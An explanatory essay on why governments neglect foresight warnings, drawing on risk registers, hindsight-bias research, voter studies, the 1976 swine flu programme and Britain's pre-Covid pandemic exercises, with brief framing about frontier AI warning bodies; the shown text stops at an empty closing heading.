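# Why government foresight warnings go unheeded and what that means for AI risk

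## What counts as an unheeded warning

Government foresight is the organised study of possible futures to inform decisions that a government takes now. Governments keep lists of national risks, rehearse emergencies and pay scientists to look several decades ahead, and some parliaments have a committee for long-term questions. Much of this work produces warnings, which are statements that a particular harm may come, usually with advice on what to do beforehand. Many disasters have happened after somebody gave such a warning and the government did little about it.

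Several governments have set up institutes whose job includes warning them about the dangers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Any institution with this kind of job is a warning body. How much good the new institutes can do depends partly on their science and partly on how governments tend to respond to warnings. There is a long record of those responses to learn from, mostly about pandemics and floods.

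### The forms foresight takes

A risk register is a list of possible emergencies, each scored for how likely it is and how much damage it would do. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a fuller internal government assessment and has 95 entries. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the scoring. Likelihood is the chance of the event happening within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for attacks, because malicious threats change faster. It is scored from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%), and impact is scored from minor to catastrophic. Officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding very unlikely extremes. A pandemic caused by a currently unknown pathogen gets the top impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%.

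The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) is a separate list of 26 slow-moving problems, including AI, climate change and antimicrobial resistance. The British science ministry also keeps its own AI risk register, which includes scenarios of losing control of AI systems, according to a minister's parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

A preparedness exercise is a simulated emergency in which officials test their plans. Afterwards, the organisers write an after-action report on what went wrong and what to change. In October 2016, for example, British ministers and officials acted out an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus.

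Long-range studies look much further ahead. The Foresight Future Flooding project of 2002–04 used a computer model and panels of about 45 senior scientists to estimate British flood risk up to 2100 under four scenarios (Penning-Rowsell, Evans and colleagues, *From flood science to flood policy*, 2013).

A futures committee is a group of elected legislators responsible for long-term questions. The leading example is Finland's Committee for the Future, which discusses future possibilities and problems with the government. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that compares its members' policies, reports that Lithuania has since set up its own version.

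These forms differ in how closely they are tied to a decision. An exercise tests plans that a department already has, so the people who would have to fix the plans usually take part. A study of the year 2100 has no obvious group of people who would have to act on it. Members of a futures committee can question ministers but do not run a department.

### How a warning travels

A warning protects people only if seven conditions are met. Someone must have evidence for expecting the harm and must put it in a report. A person with power must read the report and believe it. One named department or official, the owner, must take responsibility for acting, have the money to act, and do the work. Later, someone must check that the work was done and has lasted.

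Ordinary losses at each link are enough to stop most warnings. If each of the seven links held nine times in ten, independently of the others, fewer than half of all warnings would get through (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). In practice the links are surely not independent, since a minister who cares about a subject will tend to find both an owner and the money. Still, the calculation may help explain why a search for the culprit behind an unheeded warning can fail to find one.

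The early links may fail more often than people suppose. The political scientist Christoph Meyer led a research project on warnings of war and mass atrocity. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*, the project began with a puzzle: if past warnings were as plentiful, good and timely as later writers claimed, could governments really have ignored them all? In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) reports that the literature tends to overestimate the supply of warnings and underestimate how hard it is to persuade anyone with them. Many of the warnings his team examined were vague or hedged. He wants warners to state the likelihood, timing, scale and form of the harm, and to suggest something the reader can do about it today.

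Decision makers who receive warnings are in a difficult position too. Meyer argues that experts rarely come across warnings in their own work, while decision makers get them constantly and from all sides, typically with a request for more spending. Decision makers have learned to ask whose interest a warning serves. On most subjects they also hear from several experts who disagree.

Meyer also asks for clarity about who is responsible for acting on a warning, or for deciding not to. The British register has "risk owners", who must show at each update how chronic problems such as AI make sudden emergencies worse. This makes them responsible for the assessment, but the remedy may need another ministry's staff and budget, and the scoring method doesn't settle who will supply them. The OECD similarly reports that foresight in Finland works best inside the ministries' existing structures, and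 that a central unit with too much control risks becoming slow and losing touch with each sector's practical problems.

A government can be good at producing warnings but weak at acting on them. The EU's own security think tank, EUISS (2024), considers the EU's conflict early warning system a good example of how to combine statistical forecasts with diplomatic and intelligence analysis. But the system lacks a mechanism to make sure that preventive action follows and continues. EUISS recommends agreeing in advance on how to respond to warnings, strengthening follow-up, and providing dedicated funding.

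Follow-up can be a government's own account of its progress, such as the UK Government's (2026) implementation report on its Resilience Action Plan. Tracking is stricter because it requires someone other than the owner to check regularly whether the owner has carried out the recommendations that the government accepted.

### The five steps of uptake

Uptake is what a government does with a warning. It comes in five steps, and each needs a different kind of proof.

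| Step | What the record has to show |
|---|---|
| Known | A responsible minister or official received the warning |
| Accepted in words | The government agreed with it, in public or in writing |
| Funded | A budget contains money for the measure |
| Carried out | The measure exists and works |
| Sustained | It still exists and works years later, after changes of budget and government |

In a hypothetical country, waterworks disinfect drinking water with imported sodium hypochlorite. An exercise shows that they hold nine days' supply and that a port closure could last thirty. The organisers recommend a forty-day reserve, which would cost six million a year. The minister accepts the recommendation in full and hands it to a working group, which makes the reserve a priority in the next national resilience strategy. But the strategy has no budget, the official who chaired the group changes jobs,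 and no one asks the finance ministry for the money. Three years later the waterworks still hold nine days' supply. At any point in those years, the government could truthfully have told parliament that it had accepted the recommendation.

That warning stopped at the second step. It would have reached the third if the budget had included a line for it, and the fourth if the tanks had been filled. The fifth step is harder than it looks because hypochlorite loses strength in storage, so somebody has to keep replacing it even in years when no port closes.

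A warning is unheeded if it was well founded and there was time to act on it, but the response stopped before anyone carried out an adequate measure. No government can pay for every precaution against 95 risks, so a warning does not count as unheeded if the government weighed it and gave reasons for declining to act. Those reasons can still be disputed.

The lower steps are much easier to prove than the higher ones. When Penning-Rowsell and colleagues assessed the flooding project about seven years later, they counted citations on the web and in journals, wrote to a small number of key people in flood policy, and searched policy documents for references to the project. They did not rely on new flood schemes, which might take decades to appear, and they thought value for money too difficult to judge. These choices seem reasonable for a study that looks to 2100, but a citation can only establish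 that people knew of a warning or agreed with it. Attribution is also a problem, as the researchers concede, because a government that acts may have had other reasons.

### When a warning is well founded

Governments are right to ignore some warnings. A warning is well founded if the evidence available at the time supported it. Later evidence does not count, including whether the disaster happened. Applying this test requires a document that predates the event and is specific enough that a reader at the time could have told it apart from general worry. The next step is to check whether the data and methods behind the warning were sound by the standards of the day, and what other competent people thought at the time.

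Leaving out the disaster may feel odd, but the British pandemic score makes the reason plain. Suppose that a 5–25% chance over five years is exactly right. Then in 75–95% of five-year periods no such pandemic comes, and anyone who judged by the outcome would mark an accurate warning as a mistake. Conversely, a careless prophet who predicts catastrophe every year will eventually have one to point to. With a large number of warnings at the same score, one can check the scores as a set: between one in twenty and one in four of the events should happen. A single warning allows no such check, and one has to go back to the evidence. (A warning that a government acts on although the harm does not come is a false alarm, and the fear of false alarms is one of the reasons why decision makers wait.)

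### Hindsight bias

The test is hard to apply fairly because people who know how events turned out find it difficult to set that knowledge aside. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it makes an outcome seem more likely once people know it happened than it seemed beforehand. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper by Fischhoff, describes the classic experiment. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the passage and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same passage with a final sentence that gave the outcome. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four endings were false.

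In all 24 comparisons across six runs of the experiment, students thought an outcome was more likely if they had read that it happened. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. The estimate for a British victory rose from 33.8% to 57.2%. False outcomes had this effect too, so the students were not simply learning what had really happened.

The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who read of a British victory gave the most weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses, while those who read of a Gurkha victory thought the same remark rather irrelevant. In further experiments, students who knew an ending overestimated how much they would have known without it, and how much other people had known without it. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal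 is always crystal clear." Anyone who reads an old file after a disaster and wonders how officials missed a warning in it is in much the same position as these students.

The evidence for hindsight bias in general is broad. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that counted over 800 articles, and safety experts often name the bias as an obstacle to learning from accidents. Replications of the original experiment have had more mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online atlas of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. Both failed replications added the same question about depressive symptoms, so they may be two reports of one study.

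People may also be able to correct for the bias. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which participants who knew the outcome first put its likelihood at 59%, then at 49% when told to judge as if they did not know it. This seems to conflict with Fischhoff's finding that people could not ignore an ending on request. But it is at least a reason to ask explicitly, using the dated documents, what a competent reader would have concluded on that day.

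### Why successful prevention leaves few traces

Hindsight distorts how people see warnings that came before a disaster, and warnings that prevented one tend to be overlooked entirely. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) points out that people blame the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg but would have given him little credit for steering round it. The same essay mentions a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about the ozone layer as an example of exaggeration because the predicted harm never came, even though governments had meanwhile agreed to phase out the chemicals responsible. This problem is acute in public health because successful measures can create the illusion that nobody needed them, according to *How social learning shapes the efficacy of preventative health behaviors*. Kennedy made much the same point about intelligence work when he told CIA staff,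 "Your successes are unheralded--your failures are trumpeted" (*Remarks Upon Presenting an Award to Allen W. Dulles*, 1961).

Collections of famous ignored warnings start from disasters, so they overstate how often warnings fail, and readers cannot tell from them by how much. Suppose that governments receive 100 well-founded warnings and act on 60 of them, that harm would follow in a quarter of the cases if nobody acted, and that action prevents it four times in five. The 40 neglected warnings then end in 10 disasters and the 60 heeded ones in 3. A researcher who starts from those 13 disasters will find an unheeded warning behind 10 of them, or 77%, although governments neglected only 40% of the warnings. The sample leaves out the 12 disasters that action prevented.

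Prevention rarely makes the news, but it leaves some evidence, such as a budget line, a contract or a higher dyke. That is the main argument for using such evidence to grade how far a warning was heeded, since the absence of a disaster could be luck.

The cases in the following sections concern pandemics and floods because warnings about them are unusually well documented. The warnings have dates, and inquiries, auditors or researchers have since examined many of the files. The cases also include Dutch flood policy and several bodies whose recommendations a government is legally required to answer, so that the set is not made up only of failures. The cases are not a random sample, and most come from rich democracies with open records, so they cannot show how often governments neglect warnings. They can show at which link a particular warning stopped, and whether features such as a named owner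 or independent tracking coincided with action. Even a consistent pattern would not prove that these features caused the action, since a country that takes floods seriously may well build both the strong institutions and the dykes.

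## Why decision makers wait

A minister can believe a well-founded warning and still delay acting on it. Precautions take money that could go to hospitals and schools, the harm may never come, and better evidence may emerge next year. These are sometimes good reasons to wait.

### The expected-loss rule

By the simplest test, a precaution is worth taking if p × L > C, where p is the probability of the harm, L is the loss the precaution would avoid, and C is its cost. L is usually smaller than the total damage because few measures prevent all of it. For a precaution that lasts many years, the expected benefit is the sum of p × L for each year.

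Suppose a town can build a flood barrier for 40 million that will last 20 years. The chance of a flood is 2% a year, and the barrier would prevent 200 million of damage in a flood. On average it saves 4 million a year, or 80 million over its life, twice what it costs. Discounting future savings at 4% a year reduces the total to about 54 million, so the town should still build it. If a single loss of 200 million would ruin the town, it might even pay more than 54 million for the barrier.

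Now suppose the mayor has a four-year term and counts only what happens within it. The barrier saves 16 million in four years but costs 40 million, so the mayor leaves it to a successor, who faces the same calculation. Over 20 years, the barrier pays for itself if the annual flood risk is above 1%. Over four years, the risk has to be above 5%, or above 20% if building takes three of those years. A town can therefore face a serious risk for decades even if every mayor calculates correctly.

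How the town pays also matters. A 20-year loan at 4% would cost about 3 million a year, or 12 million during the mayor's term. If the barrier were built quickly, the benefits within the term would then exceed the payments, even for the short-sighted mayor.

### Do voters reward prevention?

The mayor might still build if voters gave credit for savings that come later. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters did so in five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared the vote for the president's party in some 3,000 counties with disaster damage and federal spending over the previous three years. They separated relief, which pays for losses after a disaster, from preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning. Their model compared each county with itself over time and accounted for national swings, so a county's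 permanent politics or geography could not produce the result.

Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but only for payments that went directly to individuals. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

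Healy and Malhotra also estimated that counties with 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles had about 0.105% less damage in the next. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so 1% more spending, which cost $6.7 million, saved about $49 million. That is a saving of $7.37 per dollar in one cycle, or about $15 once they added later cycles and allowed for interest and wear. People often quote the $15 without its uncertainty. The study's standard error implies a 95% range of very roughly $1.60 to $13 for the single-cycle figure. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and Healy and Malhotra expect the next project to save somewhat less if governments have already picked the most urgent ones.

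Their results only partly fit the story of the short-sighted mayor. Spending just before an election did not count for more with voters than earlier spending, as it should have if voters remembered only the last few months. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that started and finished within a single presidential term, so a longer term of office might not help much.

Later work suggests that voters do care about prevention. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged a hypothetical governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. In a follow-up survey in 2023, when Covid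 was less on people's minds, most people again put prevention first.

These findings can both be right, because survey respondents are told what the governor spent on prevention, while real voters may never find out. Gilens and colleagues suggest this explanation. They also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief, and politicians who believe that have little reason to tell voters about a levee. Real votes offer some support for the survey. State legislatures put 11 disaster preparedness measures to referendum between 1990 and 2022, and nine (82%) passed, compared with 75% of such referendums in general. But 11 measures is a small sample, and voters in a referendum, like the survey respondents, are told what they are paying for.

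Voters may also doubt that prevention will work. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in flood-prone southern Malawi to choose between pairs of invented parliamentary candidates. They favoured candidates who had worked on relief over those who had worked on preparedness. When they were told that the preparedness had reduced the damage, they valued it about as much as effective relief. Hartmann also describes a study of droughts in Brazil in which voters rewarded the president's party for spending on both relief and preparedness, though the effect of relief spending was larger and more robust.

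Visible prevention may earn votes, based on evidence from one American programme. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for disaster preparedness and involved local businesses and community leaders. The Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in the counties involved between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere, according to Healy and Malhotra, who warn that other differences between the counties could explain it. Voters seem to like prevention but rarely see it. That is more hopeful than indifference, but it still leaves a minister with little to gain before the next election.

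### Signals, noise and predictable surprises

Elections cannot be the whole explanation, because generals miss warnings too. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor explained the American failure with two terms from communications engineering: signals, which are information that points to the coming harm, and noise, which is the irrelevant or misleading information that arrives with them. American intelligence had signs that Japan might attack Pearl Harbor. It also had signs pointing to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. Earlier false alarms had lowered the country's guard, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

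The economist Thomas Schelling listed reasons governments are taken by surprise in his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reprints in part. They include dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling, procrastination, and decisions delayed by internal disagreement. He adds that people tend not to act until they are sure the time has come, which is usually too late.

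The political scientist Richard Betts was more pessimistic. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) argues that no reorganisation of intelligence agencies can prevent every major failure, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and reforms that follow one disaster fade before the next. Betts thinks the worst failures come mainly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. The standard remedies also create problems. Planning for the worst case, for example, produces a stream of expensive alarms, and a devil's advocate whose job is to disagree soon becomes easy to ignore. His later book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, allows that these built-in weaknesses are "not immune to defeat", in the words of a review on the CIA's website, but he remained sceptical that better organisation would overcome them.

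In *Predictable surprises*, the management scholars Bazerman and Watkins (2008) criticise leaders for failing to prevent predictable surprises, which are events that catch people out although they had all the information they needed to anticipate them and their consequences. Their examples include the weak airline security before the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that leaders in such cases know a problem exists and is getting worse, but fixing it costs money now, while the benefit is uncertain and comes later. A small group that profits from the status quo may also lobby against change. They blame psychological, organisational and political barriers, which they believe leaders can lower.

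Their argument can be criticized for hindsight bias, but they also named one predictable surprise in advance. In 2004, according to IBTimes UK's *UK floods*, they called climate change probably the most significant predictable surprise that society was ignoring.

The two accounts disagree partly because they deal with different kinds of danger. Betts wrote mostly about enemies who hide their plans and can change them. Floods and pandemics are different. Nobody can give the year of the next great one, but we know that it will come, and a government can build a dyke or stock masks without knowing the date. Betts's argument is therefore a much better excuse for a government that fails to foresee when a disaster will happen than for one that never prepared for that kind of disaster. The two accounts also agree more than their titles suggest, because both put much of the blame on leaders who already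 had the information.

### How a skilled warning body can be wrong most of the time

Even an excellent warning body will issue many false warnings if the harms it watches for are rare. Suppose it examines 1,000 possible threats, of which 20 are real. If it detects 90% of the real threats and raises false alarms about only 5% of the others, it will issue 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones.

| | Real threat | No real threat | Total |
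|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No warning | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the body's 67 warnings, 49 (73%) are false. A warning still raises the probability that a threat is real from 2% to 27%. But a minister who has received five warnings has about a one in five chance of having seen only false ones, and might understandably think the body is useless.

Under the expected-loss rule, a precaution that costs 10 million and would avoid a loss of 100 million is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 10%. At 27%, the government should act on every warning. It would spend 670 million, mostly on threats that were never real, and avoid 1.8 billion in losses. If the precaution cost 40 million, the threshold would be 40%, so acting on every warning would be a mistake and the minister should ask for better evidence.

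Someone who dismisses every warning can build up a good record of accuracy. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. The official said that worriers had predicted war every year, and added, "I denied it each time. I was only wrong twice." The two errors were the world wars, but the official was still right about 96% of the time.

### The swine flu programme of 1976

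In early 1976 a new influenza virus broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One recruit died, and tests later suggested that about 230 had caught it. The virus resembled viruses found in pigs, which scientists linked to the pandemic of 1918, and few people under 50 had any immunity. The government responded unusually quickly. In March David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control, recommended a vaccine for the whole population. President Ford announced the programme on 24 March, and Congress soon provided $135 million.

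But the virus did not spread beyond Fort Dix, and there was no pandemic. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers, so in August Congress made the federal government liable for injury claims. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people. By December doctors were reporting cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, and the government suspended the programme. Later studies put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

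The false alarm doesn't show that the warning was unfounded. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg wrote for the government, reports that the experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at roughly 2% to 20%. At 2%, spending $135 million breaks even if it would avoid $6.75 billion of losses in a pandemic, and at 20% the threshold falls to $675 million. Given what people knew in March, making the vaccine looks like a reasonable bet against a repeat of 1918.

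The weaker decision was to commit in March to injecting everyone. Neustadt and Fineberg criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at that point and for not planning to reconsider. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it, and agreed on a trigger, which is a threshold set in advance for taking a stated action. An outbreak outside Fort Dix would have been an obvious one. As the months passed without such an outbreak, a pandemic became less likely, but the programme continued and the vaccine caused side effects.

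Sencer lost his job within months, and the episode became a stock example of official overreaction, which showed other health officials that a false alarm could damage their careers. It is hard to establish how much this weakened the response to later warnings, because no one can observe how officials would have behaved without it. The United States government, at least, seems to have learned something more useful. When another swine influenza virus spread in 2009, it ordered vaccine ingredients in May but waited until later to decide whether to vaccinate.

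More direct testimony of lost credibility comes from Israel. The Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. The chief of staff, David Elazar, complained that because he had been wrong in May, he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, so he failed to persuade colleagues when he was right. Betts learned of this complaint from another scholar in a private communication, so the evidence is one man's secondhand account, but it shows how a false alarm can damage credibility within five months.

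### When waiting is reasonable

The simple rule leaves out the value of waiting, which is that a government can learn more before it decides. Suppose the town's flood risk is put at 2% a year because it is equally likely to be 3.5% or 0.5%. At 0.5%, the barrier would save only 20 million over 20 years, less than the 40 million it costs. If the town builds at once, its expected net gain is 40 million. If it first spends a year on a survey that reveals the true risk, and builds only if the risk is high, the expected gain rises to 46.5 million, before the cost of the survey. If the survey takes three years, the gain falls to 39.5 million, so the town should build at once instead.

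Waiting is reasonable when someone is collecting evidence that could change the decision, and when that evidence will arrive before the harm from delay outweighs its value. The decision also depends on how fast the danger is developing. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies similar reasoning to an intelligence analyst who has seen some signs of an attack and must either alert a superior or wait to learn more. Governments can often take a cheap or reversible step while they wait, such as making a vaccine without yet using it.

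Decision makers are wrong to wait when nobody has commissioned the survey, when the precaution would be worth taking even on the most optimistic view of the risk, or when the certainty they are waiting for will not come in time. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war to argue that sorting warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" gives policymakers a false sense of security, and that the search for certainty can end very badly. If a precaution takes five years to build, decision makers have to commit to it at least five years before the harm, when the evidence will almost certainly still be ambiguous.

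## Pandemic exercises in Britain and the United States

Before Covid-19, Britain and the United States often rehearsed for epidemics. British authorities ran 13 major exercises between 2003 and 2018. American federal departments ran 74 between 2009 and 2019, including some on anthrax attacks or diseases of crops and livestock. The British record is unusually full because the UK Covid-19 Inquiry could compel officials to hand over files and testify under oath. Its report, *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), draws on more than 18,000 documents and 68 witnesses to explain why Britain was ill prepared in 2020.

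### Exercise Cygnus

Exercise Cygnus lasted three days in October 2016. More than 950 people took part, from 13 government departments, the health services, local emergency-planning groups and six prisons. They acted out the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The exercise centred on four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

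Public Health England, then the national public health agency, wrote up 22 detailed lessons. Hospitals, social care and the services that deal with the dead could not expand fast enough in a crisis. Organisations had planned separately, and participants relied on their memories of the mild 2009 pandemic instead of consulting the plans. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which raised the question of how much support care services would need to provide. Overall, the agency concluded that Britain's plans, policies and capabilities were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

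This warning was well founded by the standards of its time. It came from the government's own exercise, more than three years before Covid, and identified specific weaknesses. It was also consistent with the results of a Welsh part of Cygnus in 2014, where the most serious failing was the capacity of adult social care. Hallett notes that in 2019 many people in Britain and abroad nevertheless thought the country was among the best prepared in the world, but most of them could not have taken the Cygnus report into account because the government had not published it.

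### From the exercise to the readiness board

At a February 2017 meeting of the National Security Council's ministerial committee on emergencies, Theresa May, then prime minister, noted that pandemic influenza was the greatest risk the country faced. The ministers agreed that officials should consider whether asking people in non-essential jobs to stay at home would slow the virus. They also wanted plans for different kinds of pandemic and a look at "more radical" ways to control transmission.

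However, according to Hallett, nobody at the meeting referred to the main conclusion of Cygnus, that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. Her evidence is the minutes, which may have left out a mention of it. Still, ministers had the power to move money and staff, and there is no record that they discussed the finding that would have justified doing so.

The committee did ask for a new body, the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which officials from the Cabinet Office and the health department set up in March 2017 and jointly chaired. Its work plan covered extra capacity in health and social care, the management of deaths, staff absence in essential industries, a draft emergency law and a communications strategy. Ministers had already passed over the exercise's main finding, and the officials now left out the ministers' three boldest suggestions, which concerned staying at home,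 different kinds of pandemic and controlling transmission.

The board was supposed to finish everything by early 2018. In August 2017 Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, told the national security adviser that there was "a lack of resource committed to the programme". In April 2018 two ministers wrote to the committee's members that much had been achieved but there was more to do, and promised another update in early 2019. The committee did not meet after February 2017. The board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and its next meeting was on 23 January 2020, the day China locked down Wuhan.

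Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018 and learned about Cygnus and the board. He told the Inquiry that this reassured him, and that "essentially everything was in hand because there was a structure". The board did not meet for a year during his first 18 months in the job. A board with a work plan shows that a government has accepted a warning in words, which is the second of the five steps of uptake. Hancock seems to have taken it as evidence of the fourth step, that somebody was carrying out the work.

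The delay also affected other governments. Wales's own readiness board apparently decided to do nothing until the British board had updated the 2011 national influenza strategy. The British board never finished that update. In Northern Ireland, an official wrote in November 2019 that the position of the emergency planning branch was "dire" and that years without investment had left it unfit for purpose.

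### Exercise Alice and the missing quarantine plan

Eight months before Cygnus, health officials had rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a deadly disease caused by a coronavirus. Exercise Alice began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases, with about 650 people they might have infected. Participants asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before, when it quarantined about 17,000 people. They discussed using hotels for isolation, whether the law allowed the authorities to restrict movement, and whether asking people to stay at home and checking on them daily would be enough.

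The exercise produced 12 actions. They included developing a diagnostic test and a plan for using it on a larger scale, writing a briefing paper on the South Korean outbreak, and drawing up a plan that compared the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department was responsible for assigning each action to someone but never did. Its most senior official, Christopher Wormald, told the Inquiry that the department had partly carried out some of the actions. It completed neither the South Korean briefing nor the quarantine plan.

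In September 2016 the department's board recognised that there would be significant problems if the department had to track or quarantine thousands of people. But it had put a study of East Asian quarantine methods on hold in what it called a "workload prioritisation exercise", and the study was still on hold in 2020. A briefing paper would have taken an official only a few weeks, so the lack of anyone responsible for it explains its absence better than a shortage of money does.

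Alice was also small. Public Health England's former chief executive, Duncan Selbie, said that the agency thought of a few hundred cases as "large scale" and had never planned to do mass testing or contact tracing. After the West African Ebola epidemic, England set up four treatment centres for dangerous airborne infections, with two beds each. The programme successfully prepared England for a handful of patients, and Hallett praises it for that. But nobody had prepared for a new and severe disease that was not influenza and spread beyond a few hospital wards.

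### What the government completed

As of June 2020, the UK government's progress table listed 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons as incomplete. Scotland did better with its own list, with 8 of 22 recommendations incomplete when Covid arrived. Each government judged its own progress, perhaps by different standards, and a simple count gives a communications plan the same weight as the capacity of every care home in the country, so it is more useful to look at particular tasks.

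| Task | Exercise | State when Covid arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Draft emergency law | Cygnus | Complete |
| Managing a large number of deaths | Cygnus | Partly complete |
| Extra capacity in health and social care | Cygnus | Incomplete |
| Review of the 2011 influenza strategy | Cygnus | Incomplete |
| Briefing on South Korea's response to MERS | Alice | Not completed |
| Comparison of quarantine and self-isolation | Alice | Not completed |

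The draft law was useful as a basis for the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within days in March 2020. Officials could do much of the work on the completed tasks at their desks, but extra capacity in social care was still missing, and it required money, staff and the cooperation of thousands of private care homes.

Former ministers also told the Inquiry that Operation Yellowhammer, the government's preparation for leaving the European Union without a deal, had helped it respond to Covid. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, said it had made the country "match fit" because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. Other witnesses said that the government had larger stocks of critical medicines and understood its supply chains better. These benefits were real but accidental, and they did not include tests, contact tracers or a plan for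 care homes.

### Why the work stopped

Operation Yellowhammer is also the usual explanation for the delay. In January 2019 the Cabinet Office's emergency planners prioritised preparing for a no-deal exit and paused all other work except a few essential activities. The choice was reasonable on its face, since Britain was due to leave on 29 March and nobody knew when a pandemic would come. Under the current risk register's scoring, a pandemic from an unknown pathogen has about a 1–6% chance of occurring in any one year. An official with ten weeks to prepare for a disruption that seemed likely would naturally borrow staff from work on a danger that would probably not arrive that year.

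The explanation has two weaknesses. First, the readiness board had missed its deadline of early 2018 before the no-deal work took over, and Hammond had reported the shortage of staff in 2017. Hallett concludes that the board would not have finished on time even without Yellowhammer. Second, interruptions were normal. A Cabinet Office witness counted at least 32 emergencies since 2009 for which the office had shifted its priorities, more than two a year. If the same small team handles current emergencies and prepares for future ones, it will keep postponing the preparation. The team needed some staff who could not be moved to other work.

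Briefings to ministers recorded the pause, but in the passages that Hallett quotes, officials list what they are pausing without estimating how much danger the pause adds. Those passages therefore give little sign of a reasoned decision not to act. In November 2018 the chair of the readiness board reminded members that giving one subject priority should not mean taking priority away from others, but the board then did not meet for a year.

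Preparatory research also received little money. Between 2009 and January 2020, the health department's research institute committed about £3.8 million to "hibernated" studies, which scientists design in advance so that they can begin as soon as a new disease appears. That is about £380,000 a year, or less than 0.04% of the institute's annual budget of over £1 billion. Such studies are among the cheapest forms of preparation, and they produce the evidence a government lacks in the first weeks of an outbreak.

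Hallett also blames high turnover and a bureaucracy that produced plans and guidance instead of working systems. She believes governments came to treat exercises and reports as ends in themselves. This judgement about motives is hard to prove, but it is easier to check that exercises raised the same problems repeatedly. Exercise Shipshape, held in June 2003 after the first British case of SARS, another coronavirus disease, had already raised contact tracing, quarantine, protective equipment, spare hospital capacity and the lack of a strategy for care homes.

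### Who got to see the findings

Only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums, the groups of councils and emergency services that plan for disasters in each area, took part in Cygnus. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not see the conclusions until another organisation took legal action in 2020. In autumn 2022, it learned from the Inquiry's work that Exercise Alice had taken place. The nurses' union and private care home companies did not see the Cygnus findings either, although the findings on social care were about homes like those the companies ran.

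This may have been due to poor distribution as much as deliberate secrecy. The distribution list for the Cygnus report included every local resilience forum, and officials were supposed to post the report on a private website for emergency planners. Officials made no such attempt for Alice, and local government took no part in that exercise.

Mark Lloyd, the association's chief executive, told the Inquiry that if the association had known about the possible need for quarantine, this "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". He said this with hindsight, and councils were short of staff and money. Still, councils run or pay for much of social care, and they could not prepare for a role that nobody had told them about. Secrecy also removed a source of pressure. An opposition politician or a journalist who had read in 2017 that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic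 would probably have asked what the government was doing about it. Hallett says only that wider publication "may" have triggered a response.

### Would the lessons have helped in 2020?

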